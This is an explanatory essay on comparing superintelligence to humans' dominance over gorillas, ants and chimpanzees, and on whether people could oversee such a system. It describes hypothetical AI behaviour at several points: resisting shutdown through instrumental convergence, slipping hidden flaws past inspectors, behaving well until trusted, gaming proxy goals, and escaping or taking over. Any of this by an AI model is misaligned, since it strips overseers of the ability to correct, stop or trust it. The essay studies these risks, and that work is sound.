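# Species analogies and human oversight of superintelligence

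## What are the species comparisons, and what is oversight?

A species analogy is the claim that a superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, gorillas, ants or another animal. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has yet built a system that clearly fits that description, so there is little direct evidence about how one would behave. Some people reason instead from how other animals have fared beside humans, and many of them conclude that people could not oversee a superintelligence. Critics reply that humans differ from apes and insects in ways that invalidate the comparison.

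In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, formerly chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, suggests that Good may have been the first to see that such a machine could design still better ones. Bostrom had written his own definition in the late 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. This excludes pocket calculators and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, because each outperforms humans only in a narrow field. Neither Good nor Bostrom specified how much smarter a superintelligence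 must be, so their definitions leave open whether its lead over humans would be closer to our lead over chimpanzees or our much larger lead over ants.

### The comparisons in order of appearance

The oldest of the comparisons in common use is a scale of intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and early advocate of AI safety research, drew in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He complained that most people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. His own line started with a mouse, passed a chimpanzee, and put the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, with plenty of room beyond them. Yudkowsky wanted to correct a forecasting error. People who picture the short line expect AI to move slowly through the human range, but on the long line an AI could cross that range quickly, soon after it had looked stupid. The scale helps readers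 imagine an intelligence far above Einstein's, which all the later comparisons require, but it doesn't address who controls whom.

Bostrom approached the question of control through human dominance over other animals. His short answer to the website Edge's annual question, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), shares its title with his later book. In the answer, he attributed humanity's position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. He mentioned no particular animal and left open whether machine superintelligence would turn out well or badly.

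Bostrom made the gorilla comparison five years later, in the preface to the book. Human brains, he writes, have some capabilities that other animals' brains lack. This "modest advantage in general intelligence" led people to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of the gorillas therefore "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and if machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would likewise depend on the machines. Bostrom thinks that relatively minor changes in the brain separated humans from the other apes, and if he is right, a machine might not need godlike powers to become dominant. He uses the passage to introduce what he calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do, and adds that humans have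 one advantage because they build the machine.

A gorilla, then, illustrates dependence. Nothing in Bostrom's sentence requires humans to dislike gorillas, or gorillas to misunderstand humans.

The same book opens with Bostrom's fable of a flock of sparrows that goes looking for an owl's egg, because a grown owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat. A sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should learn how to tame owls first. The flock leaves anyway, and the two or three birds who stay behind discover that taming is very hard to work out without an owl to practise on. Although the owl is stronger than the sparrows, Bostrom's point is that people should solve the control problem before they have a superintelligence.

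Sam Harris, an American author and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, compared people to ants in his 2016 TED talk *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control over It?* He observed that people don't hate ants and may even step around them on the pavement, yet destroy them without a second thought to put up a building. He argued that machines could treat people the same way without hating them.

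The ant comparison raises a further difficulty, which is that a colony under a building site cannot understand what a building is, let alone why anyone would want one. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point when he imagined superminds whose affairs "are to human concerns as ours are to those of bacteria". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the line in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives it as an example of the weird material that Russell manages to make sound normal.

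Russell's book gave the gorilla comparison its current name, the "gorilla problem", which is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains much more intelligent machines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from a chapter of the book, Russell (2019) uses chimpanzees to answer Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because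 humans allow it.

I think this is a better argument than Yudkowsky's scale for the purpose of worrying about control.

The scale works only if minds can be ranked in a single order. Russell's argument requires only that one side's mix of abilities has given it power over the other side's survival, however the two score on particular tests. This makes his argument somewhat vague about which abilities matter.

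Recent writers have kept the worry about dependence but compare AI to a different species. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes superhuman general-purpose AI as "a second species of intelligence on Earth" and then as a "replacement species". *The Economist* had used nearly the same image in its review of Bostrom's book. Aguirre, who is at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. He adds that the future would belong to the new species even if it treated people well. He uses the comparison to argue that governments should cap the computing power that goes into such systems.

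In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith describes being bitten by his pet rabbit when he put his finger in the way, and realizing that a tiger would have killed him. People mostly keep pets weaker than themselves, so they can train the animals and restrain them if necessary. Smith thinks AI is about to end humans' similar advantage in intelligence, if it has not already. His comparison doesn't depend on humans failing to understand AI, since a tiger's owner may understand the tiger perfectly well and still be unable to restrain it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has added another comparison, that of a mother whose baby gets its way.

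These comparisons make different points. If a superintelligence cared a great deal about people, Harris's comparison to ants would no longer apply, because his point was indifference. Bostrom's comparison to gorillas would still apply, because even a gorilla in a well-guarded reserve lives there at its guards' discretion. If people could follow everything the system did, Moravec's comparison to bacteria would no longer apply, but Smith's comparison to a tiger still would.

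### What oversight requires

Oversight is people's ability to understand what an AI system does, judge it, correct it and stop it. Aguirre has a more detailed list. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, argues that superintelligent systems would be fundamentally uncontrollable on the current path, and he measures them against five properties that he thinks "meaningful human control" requires. In ordinary words they come to this:

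- Comprehensibility: people can follow what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: people can change what the system is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: the system stays within limits that people have set, whatever its goal.
- Decision override: people can reverse or replace a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown: people can turn the system off when something goes badly wrong.

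The list does not name judgement, but the other properties depend on it. An overseer with a working override still has to know which decisions to override. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people can hold formal powers without real control. For example, a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and an organisation may have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. Where safety relies on human intervention, the paper's requirements are enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity, which is the only one of the three that a stop button provides.

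Aguirre also separates control from alignment, a term he considers imprecise. Roughly, an aligned system has goals that match people's goals. The difference matters in the reserve, where the guards may want exactly what is good for the gorillas, but the gorillas still don't oversee them. Similarly, a superintelligence could in principle be kind and still be beyond anyone's control.

Researchers call a superintelligence corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it, even though it is far more capable than they are. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats corrigibility as both the most important requirement and the most paradoxical, because a corrigible superintelligence "accepts constraints it could overcome". The paper allows that a sufficiently capable agent might reason its way to accepting them because it sees that it governs better when people trust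 it. But in the paper's historical examples, Roman dictators and modern emergency governments held powers that were meant to lapse, and those powers tended to expand whenever the conditions that kept them in check weakened. The paper warns that people might hand a superintelligence one kind of problem after another simply because it handled each of them better.

### Measuring the capability gap

The capability gap is how much better the overseen system is than its overseer at a particular task, so it can differ from task to task. If Russell is right about short-term memory, chimpanzees are better than humans at recalling digits. An AI system may likewise be far ahead of its overseers at one task and behind them at another.

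Speed alone can open a gap. Aguirre's own illustration uses a company instead of animals. Its human chief executive runs at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so 400 hours, or more than two weeks, pass for the company during the executive's eight-hour night. In the newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic explains that well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around an executive who is hardly ever available, and the executive gradually loses authority (Clark, 2025). This can happen even if the employees are neither cleverer than their boss nor hostile. Clark finds the picture "quite persuasive".

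Games offer a standard way to put a number on a gap. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, is a score whose difference between two players predicts the result of a contest between them. If the stronger player leads by D points, the weaker player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Equal players have D = 0 and E = 0.5. At a difference of 200 points the weaker side can expect about 24% of the points, at 400 about 9%, and at 700 about 1.7%. The ratio between the two expected scores is easier to remember, since every further 400 points multiplies it by ten. Only the difference counts, so a gap of 400 points between two beginners predicts the same result as a gap of 400 between two grandmasters. However large D becomes, E never quite reaches zero.

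Before the formula can be applied to oversight, someone has to turn oversight into a game with many rounds and a rule for who wins. For example, an AI system might try to slip a hidden flaw past an inspector, who wins the round by catching it. An inspector rated 200 points below the AI would catch about one flaw in four. That rate would hold for that game and might be a poor guide to another. Humans and gorillas have no such rating because there is no game that both play.

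Elo ratings measure performance in contests, but oversight need not be a contest. A chess player cannot remove the opponent's queen before the first move, whereas people who deploy an AI system can limit its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists such limits, along with automated monitoring and tested response procedures, as ways to reduce the burden on human supervisors. The system may also be trying to help. Russell and Aguirre are not persuaded by these points. Russell thinks that people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, and Aguirre calls control "inherently adversarial". Both assume that the system's aims conflict with its overseers' wishes, but whether a superintelligence would have such aims is a separate question from how intelligent it is. Even Aguirre accepts that control is possible in theory, through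 formally verified systems (systems whose behaviour engineers have proved mathematically to stay within a specification) that developers would build with extreme care and extend gradually. He thinks that this would mean reversing almost everything about how companies now develop AI.

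## How does the argument run from animals to failed oversight?

People who compare humanity to gorillas or ants seldom write the argument out, and a listener can accept the picture without noticing how many claims it contains. As an argument about oversight, it runs roughly like this:

1. Humans dominate the other animals.
2. Humans dominate them because humans are more intelligent.
3. A superintelligence would exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed those animals, or by more.
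4. Therefore, humans could not oversee a superintelligence.

The closest published version is the "second species argument". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named it in 2020 in *AGI safety from first principles*, where he worried that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 page on a wiki of arguments about AI, sets it out in numbered steps much like those above. Its conclusion goes beyond failed oversight to existential risk ("x-risk"), with humans losing control of the future and the future losing most of its value.

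Even the modest conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because none of the three is about oversight. The argument also needs the assumptions that whatever let humans dominate apes would let a superintelligence dominate humans, and that a species in the apes' position cannot understand, judge, correct or stop the dominant one. Much of the dispute is about these unstated assumptions.

### What the premises need

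Human dominance is the easiest part of the argument to accept. AI Impacts counts humans as dominant because, when humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way. This is clearly true of gorillas and less true of rats, but the argument requires only a few species whose survival depends on humans.

The claim that intelligence explains this dominance requires that intelligence produced humans' power, not just that humans are both the cleverest and the most powerful animals. For the human case to be evidence about other cases, intelligence would also have to produce the same result between a different pair of species, or between a species and a machine.

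The claim about margins requires a way to compare two very different gaps. Bostrom's definition doesn't set the margin, since a system could meet it and still be closer to us than we are to chimpanzees. It also matters what the system is better at. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) uses "more intelligent" to mean better at abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. Like Russell, he thinks intelligence can be compared despite its many dimensions, just as a mansion can be compared with a shack. This is reasonable for a system that is better at nearly everything, but it doesn't help with narrower systems such as calculators.

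### Power, checking and instruction

People draw three different conclusions from comparisons with animals, often together. The power conclusion is that the less intelligent side's fate depends on the more intelligent side. The checking conclusion is that the less intelligent side cannot tell whether the other side's actions are good for it. The instruction conclusion is that the less intelligent side lacks the concepts to say what it wants done.

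A chimpanzee in a zoo is in all three predicaments at once, which makes it a persuasive but confusing example. It is there because people caught it, or its grandparents, and built a fence it can't get over. It also doesn't understand the zoo's budget, but understanding it wouldn't get the chimpanzee past the fence. A human prisoner may likewise understand the prison's finances and have no way of leaving.

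The power conclusion therefore depends on what each side can do to the other. The superintelligence must be able to act in the world and to win a conflict with people trying to stop it. For oversight to fail, it must also be unwilling to accept correction. Ngo states this condition explicitly. He expects humanity to lose its place if AI systems "don't want to obey us". Animal comparisons usually leave the condition out, because whether humans would obey gorillas has never been in question.

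One argument for expecting such unwillingness is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. A system is more likely to achieve almost any final goal if it keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires resources. It might therefore resist shutdown without feeling anything like an animal's fear of death. This argument is serious, but it does not depend on the comparison with gorillas. It also assumes that the system pursues its goal very consistently. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that a system could tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a spectrum from an ordinary thermostat to a system that builds a vast mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees.

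Even with all the formal power, the weaker side may be unable to check the stronger one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult allies, and must choose somebody to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply because the prize is so large. The boy can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which of them have his interests at heart and which can merely appear reasonable. Even if he can hire and dismiss anyone he likes, he doesn't know whom to dismiss. The example doesn't rely on any premise about one species dominating another.

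The checking conclusion depends on the weaker side being unable to judge the work, by its results or otherwise, and unable to find trustworthy help. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, point out that individuals already deal with companies more competent than themselves. People could similarly keep track of which AI systems have proved trustworthy and make the systems compete for their business. Cotra's heir would do better with a few decades of records on each applicant, though the records would mislead him if an applicant planned to behave well only until he was hired.

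The conclusion about instruction depends on a claim about concepts. A chimpanzee can make it clear that it wants a banana, but it can't ask for a vaccination. Humans would be in the same position only if they wanted some things from a superintelligence that they couldn't describe even roughly, even with its help. This is a much stronger claim than the familiar one that instructions are hard to get right. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the familiar claim with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. Midas had the concept of food but forgot to mention it in his wish.

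The three conclusions need different premises, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the others. If greater intelligence did not bring dominance, the conclusion about power would be doubtful, but people might still be unable to check or instruct a system that did not dominate them.

### Does intelligence explain dominance?

Carlsmith is worried about AI, yet he calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". He observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees. He also notes that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can steer the process that produces their possible successors. In three lists of counterarguments that she wrote or co-wrote, Grace makes the point about mice with elephants, which do not dominate gnats, moths or beetles.

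*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the objection about mice more general. Humans and chimpanzees are a single case, and the author, who claims no expertise, would like to see more. As far as the author can tell, chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape to suit themselves, and the leopards they live alongside kill them fairly often. The author also knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the whole local ecosystem.

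Humans dominate many species, but a defender of the argument can't count these as a large sample, because humans are one of the two parties every time. Take ten species, one of them human. They form 45 pairs, nine of which include humans. Suppose that the more intelligent species dominates in all nine and, as the post suggests, in none of the other 36. Everything peculiar to humans is then present in all nine cases, so we can't use them to tell whether intelligence, hands or speech was decisive.

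The post's author suggests replacing "smarter animal wins" with a qualitative divide between humans and other animals, and suspects that language and the accumulation of knowledge produced it. This preserves part of the premise, because mice and chimpanzees are on the same side of the divide and so are no longer a counterexample. But the claim about margins becomes much harder to establish, because a second divide must now separate a superintelligence from humans, however far above them it is. The author considers it an open question whether such a divide exists and has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it does. A commenter adds that nobody knows where the next threshold is. This uncertainty should not reassure optimists much, since a naturalist who had studied only chimpanzees and leopards would have had little reason to predict humans.

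Grace also looks for the effects of intelligence within our own species. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls short of domination. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also help people gain power. This is weaker evidence than the mice, because all these people sit close together on Yudkowsky's long scale. We would expect the differences between them to have modest effects even if a much larger difference in intelligence were decisive.

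Another commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that the cleverer side would win even a direct confrontation. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the better player usually wins. Many real conflicts are more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who commits to going straight, and makes sure the other driver knows it, can beat a cleverer opponent, whose best remaining move is to swerve. In the commenter's words, "stupid can beat smart". But this strategy only works if the less clever side can threaten serious harm, as a driver can with a car, and gorillas have no comparable threat.

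In 2015, Bostrom responded to the objection that humans would at least start out with an off switch for a superintelligence. In remarks that AI Impacts quotes, he said that humans have an off switch too, and mimed choking. Chimpanzees have not used it, he argued, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would do this much better than we do.

This argument is better than the bare comparison because it specifies which ability matters. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but cannot plan on anything like the human scale, so their failure to rule mice does not count against it. Ngo is similarly specific. He says humans control the world by coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology, and he expects AI systems to become better at the kinds of tasks through which people exert that control. But once the premise is about planning, coordination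 and technology, the comparison with animals adds little. The argument's defenders have to show that an AI system would be better than people at these things, and that this advantage would be enough to defeat people who had prepared for it.

### Which animal, and which of its properties?

Critics of the gorilla analogy ask which properties of the animal the speaker is attributing to the software, and how anyone established that the software has them. Short versions of the argument move from software being better at some tasks to its being generally smarter, then to its pursuing a future of its own, and then to its having power over people who object. Each of these steps needs evidence, and the phrase "much smarter than us" doesn't provide any.

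Carlsmith can answer the critics because his own case for worry doesn't rest on chimpanzees. He describes AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining power over people. His argument for an existential catastrophe has six premises, and he gives each a rough probability. Together, these implied about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 when he published the report in April 2021, and he raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Readers who think these numbers are far too high or far too low can say which premise they would change.

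People sometimes liken training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but may maul you when it grows up. They could as easily have chosen a golden retriever. These examples show that a careful upbringing can end badly or well, but not how often to expect either result. Critics suspect that speakers choose the chimpanzee for the impression it gives.

A fairer method would be to count all the cases in which a less capable party supervises a more capable one, including the reassuring ones. Grace and Young mention a few. A child monarch such as Henry VI of England may struggle to act in his own interests, whatever his official powers, because his advisers are so much more competent. But people have mostly stopped companies from overpowering them, and they don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its job. Grace and Young also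 observe that most colonised countries eventually gained independence from more powerful ones, although unequal power need not involve unequal intelligence.

So the count would be mixed, and people would disagree about which cases to include. The stronger party in these examples is never better at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would be. Defenders of the chimpanzee analogy can fairly add that nobody has a superintelligence to study. Anyone who expects future systems to behave like today's helpful software is also extrapolating from a favourite case. That is a good reason to distrust the retriever analogy, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee analogy more informative.

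### The weaker version

Careful defenders make a weaker claim for the comparison. In 2024, Carlsmith reduced it to a single premise, that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He keeps it only as an intuition pump, a picture that prompts a judgement without proving it. On the weaker version, human history shows only that dominance through intelligence is possible, since it has happened once. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who says that oversight will hold.

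The objection about a sample of one does not apply here, because a single case is enough to show that something is possible, provided that intelligence caused the outcome in that case. The mice and the leopards are equally irrelevant here.

But it is easy to show that something is possible. By the same standard, the companies Grace and Young mention show that less capable parties can sometimes keep more capable ones in check.

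The burden of proof also depends on what someone is proposing or claiming. A company that wants to build a superintelligence, and assures the public that its staff will be able to correct it, owes the public evidence, much as a drug company does before it sells a new drug. The gorilla example is a useful reply to such a company if its only evidence is that intelligence doesn't bring power. But somebody who says that oversight is bound to fail is also making a claim, and the weaker version of the argument doesn't support that claim. Aguirre comes close to making it, so he has to rely on his other arguments.

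Swoboda and colleagues take on part of this heavier burden by answering sceptics who say that humans will have several chances to intervene, for example by withholding weapons from the system or switching it off. Apart from the choice not to build a superintelligence at all, they doubt that these opportunities would help much. They think a system so much better at planning and persuasion would probably find ways to get resources without human help. But a system more persuasive than any human might still fail to make a particular guard hand over a key. Whether it succeeds depends on how far persuasive skill can exceed the human level, and on whether the guard has to listen.

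## Could ants have directed humans?

Even if a superintelligence never tried to escape human control and did whatever people told it to do, they would still have to decide what to tell it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) that this would be a serious difficulty in itself. He expects a superintelligence to have options that no human could have thought of. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one that a human had thought of. He therefore imagines that ants had somehow been in a position to direct humans, since it is easy to name things that people can do and ants can't conceive of, such as developing a fungicide.

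The chapter defends the instruction conclusion, the one about missing concepts. Conitzer sets aside most other difficulties. The humans in his stories do what the ants have directed them to do, and he doesn't ask how ants could have arranged this. Nor does he ask whether it is right for humans to serve ants, or for an AI to serve people. He uses "alignment" to mean that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. An entomologist who looked after a colony as she thought best would not count as aligned, because the ants would have had no say in what she did.

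Another rule, "no cyborgs and no biohacking", keeps everyone's brain roughly as it is today. People may still add to their knowledge, improve their tools and consult the AI in conversation. Critics of the analogy can emphasize these permissions, since ants can do very little of this.

### Seven memoirs

Conitzer writes each story as a short memoir by a human in the ants' service. The first narrator builds bridges for a colony, spears anteaters, and finds the work deeply satisfying. Then ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have never studied disease, because their instructions cover only tasks that ants have concepts for. They go on supporting the surviving ants.

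The ants could instead give the humans a goal and let them find their own ways to meet it. In the next memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release each animal right beside some ants to spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats a great many ants first, which saddens the humans, but this method gives them the most satisfaction on average. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the same fault in general terms. People and AI agents alike tend to maximise a measurable proxy for a value once the proxy becomes the objective. The familiar example is Bostrom's superintelligence that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual version of that story, the designers should have seen the disaster coming, but Conitzer points out that the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm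 and that nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

Tighter restrictions would prevent the farms, but the disease would return. In one version, the humans can study whatever they like in their spare time but act for the ants only in the old ways. This could happen if the ants had trained them by demonstration or had forbidden them to act on theories that ants can't understand. The humans quickly identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies still collapse, which leaves the humans with fewer bridges to build and more time for research.

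In another version, the humans are only allowed to give advice. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, although an ant that knows where a predator is can't always avoid it. The humans cannot explain infectious disease at all. Conitzer connects this arrangement with "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a safer alternative to AI agents. Such a system would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world.

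In the fifth memoir, humans may act on their theories only if ants could recognise the action. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide, and the fungus eventually spreads anyway. Conitzer adds that even this rule might leave a loophole, since the humans could lead healthy ants towards anteaters and then collect the reward for rescuing them at the last minute.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a training method with a similar restriction. Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains a system to choose the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later rewards. The system can therefore learn a long plan that nobody understands, as long as the plan pays off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take out the later rewards and put an overseer's approval in their place, so that the system maximises

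r = r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the approval is the overseer's own estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action actually turned out. A plan whose point the overseer can't see earns no extra approval, so training gives the system no reason to learn it. In one respect this is stricter than the rule in the memoir, where the ants had to recognise the action but not the reason for it.

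In the sixth memoir, the humans have almost complete freedom, but they may not alter a few things the ants hold sacred, above all the Ant Hill. By now the humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy to guard the ants against new diseases, meteorites and the ageing of the sun. The ants stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer thinks some readers might accept this. He worries that a whole universe works for one species on one planet, and that the ants might have liked to live on other planets too, even in slightly modified hills.

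In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It has decided that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer links the Council to Stuart Russell's proposal for an AI that is uncertain about human preferences and learns them from behaviour. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that this proposal is attractive because an uncertain system has a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off. But deference doesn't solve the Council's problem, because an ant that understood relativity would be so different from any actual ant that there may be no fact about what the actual ants would want. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would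 be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

The humans don't rebel in any of these stories, and a reliable off switch would not have saved any ants from the fungus. The ants also hadn't simply left something out of a wish, as King Midas did. In *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which includes the final version of the chapter, the editors Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli describe the challenge as one of "deep epistemic mismatch". If Conitzer is right, people would still have this problem even if they made a superintelligence perfectly obedient.

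### Do researchers have something milder in mind?

Conitzer then asks why so many talented researchers work on methods that his stories seem to discredit. He suspects that many of them are thinking of a weaker kind of AI, some because they haven't come to terms with what the stronger kind would mean. Some people do mean the stronger kind. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, said that picturing such an AI as an Einstein at everything understates the gap between it and humans. He had in mind a gap like the one between the average human and a mouse or an ant.

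One milder possibility is that there is "not much further to go" beyond the human level. A superintelligence might understand every topic about as well as a very talented person could almost understand one topic after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning well enough to contribute to decisions, with a lot of effort and some help. Conitzer considers two reasons for this view. The first is that the human brain might already be close to the best that a mind of its general type can be, which he finds implausible because humans appeared so recently. The second is that language, culture and help from AI might let people keep extending what they understand. He finds this more plausible, but it requires that nothing significant lies permanently beyond human learning, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He offers quantum physics as possible counterevidence,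 because people have made little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of it in the century since its development.

Quantum physics is a weak example for Conitzer's purpose. Physicists who find the theory baffling can still calculate with it, and engineers use it to design lasers. Someone who wanted a better laser from a superintelligence could ask for one. A better example would be a subject on which people can't even say what they want, but he has already explained why he can't supply one.

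Conitzer finds it more realistic that an AI might be vastly superior in some respects and still inferior in others. Such a system might rapidly deploy an organism that kills everyone, even though it couldn't develop a truly new scientific theory or keep itself going for more than a year. He thinks it makes sense to work on alignment methods for systems like this, whether or not the methods would suit a true superintelligence.

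Conitzer also describes shallow imitation, in which AI copies people extremely well but understands very little, and occasionally makes an odd mistake that gives it away. Speed and scale could make such a system dangerous, or its presence could slowly damage something society depends on. He doesn't estimate how likely this is. He suspects this case overlaps with the case of special abilities, since a dangerous system could have some of both.

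Conitzer raises two more possibilities about what people could contribute. An AI short of superintelligence might be able to build one and might help people decide how to direct it, though he expects it to be about as unsure as they are. Or an AI might surpass people intellectually in every way but have no access to what it is like to be human, just as a colour scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room would not know what it is like to see red. People would have something to teach that system, whereas the Council in the last memoir gets hardly anything from its ants.

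### An overseer that can learn

The analogy is weakest here, because an ant has no concepts to extend. A Londoner in the plague year of 1665 had no concept of a bacterium either, but could have asked a superior being to find out what was killing people and stop it. That request covers antibiotics, rat control and methods that nobody has thought of yet. Words such as "cause" and "cure" let people refer to things they know nothing about. People would therefore be unlikely to repeat the mistake of the first memoir, in which nobody could ask for research.

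A request this general brings back the danger of anteater farms. The being might stop the plague by killing everyone who was infected. The Londoner would probably have thought to rule that out, but there might be other harms that no Londoner would have thought of. Humans, unlike ants, have the chance to discover such harms afterwards and change the instruction, and they may get help with this. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* describes recursive reward modelling, in which developers reward a system for helping its human instructor define better goals for it. Some harms would still be irreversible by the time anybody noticed them. The method also relies on the system helping honestly, which Conitzer's rules guarantee but actual developers can't.

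The prospects for advice improve even more. Bengio and colleagues want their system to summarise its explanations and then justify each argument in depth if a person or another AI asks. Unlike ants, people could use a recipe for a fungicide to manufacture it without fully understanding why it worked, although they would then be trusting the adviser.

Some evidence suggests that people can learn concepts from a machine that outperforms them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn. In their own small demonstrations, new words let them control the length and variety of a language model's answers. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Lisa Schut and others, who extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero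 and taught them to four grandmasters who had won world titles. But the experimenters chose such strong players because a learner has to be able to grasp the new concept, and Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap in communication. The grandmasters also knew from the start that they wanted to win at chess and only had to learn new ways to do it, whereas the Council's difficulty is about the goals themselves.

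People's ability to learn also weakens the fifth memoir's restriction, but doesn't remove it. In 2016 AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who saw only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that a system trained by their method would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. But they allow approval to come from slow and expensive procedures, including prediction markets and entire research projects. People can approve more actions as they learn more, whereas the list of actions an ant can recognise never grows.

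People can change their minds about what is sacred, too. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) goes further and argues that human values need to adapt to keep pace with AI, with both sides shaping the values of a shared society. This would avoid the rigidity of the Ant Hill, but if a superintelligence helps form people's wishes and then carries them out, it becomes hard to tell who is instructing whom. Revising a value after reflection is different from having a much cleverer party talk you out of it, and people may not be able to tell which has happened.

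The Council could at least ask humans questions and get answers, and it would find some of the answers easy. Conitzer himself writes that the ants, if they understood the anteater farms, would think them worse than having no humans at all. Hardly anybody would dispute this judgement about what ants would want if they understood more. The same is true of the fungus. So the doubt about whether such preferences exist applies much more to some possibilities, such as travel near the speed of light, than to others. For a human overseer, the instruction conclusion is then reduced to the claim that some possible futures may be so unfamiliar that people have no settled wishes about them and couldn't form any without becoming a different kind of creature. This is a real limit, but people could still ask for a great deal.

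### Does a limited but safe arrangement count as failure?

The seven stories also differ in how badly they end. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than they would have been without humans. When the humans are confined to fixed tasks, advice or recognisable actions, the ants die of a fungus that would presumably have killed them anyway, but they have bridges and protection until then. In the sixth memoir, the ants are safer than ants have ever been.

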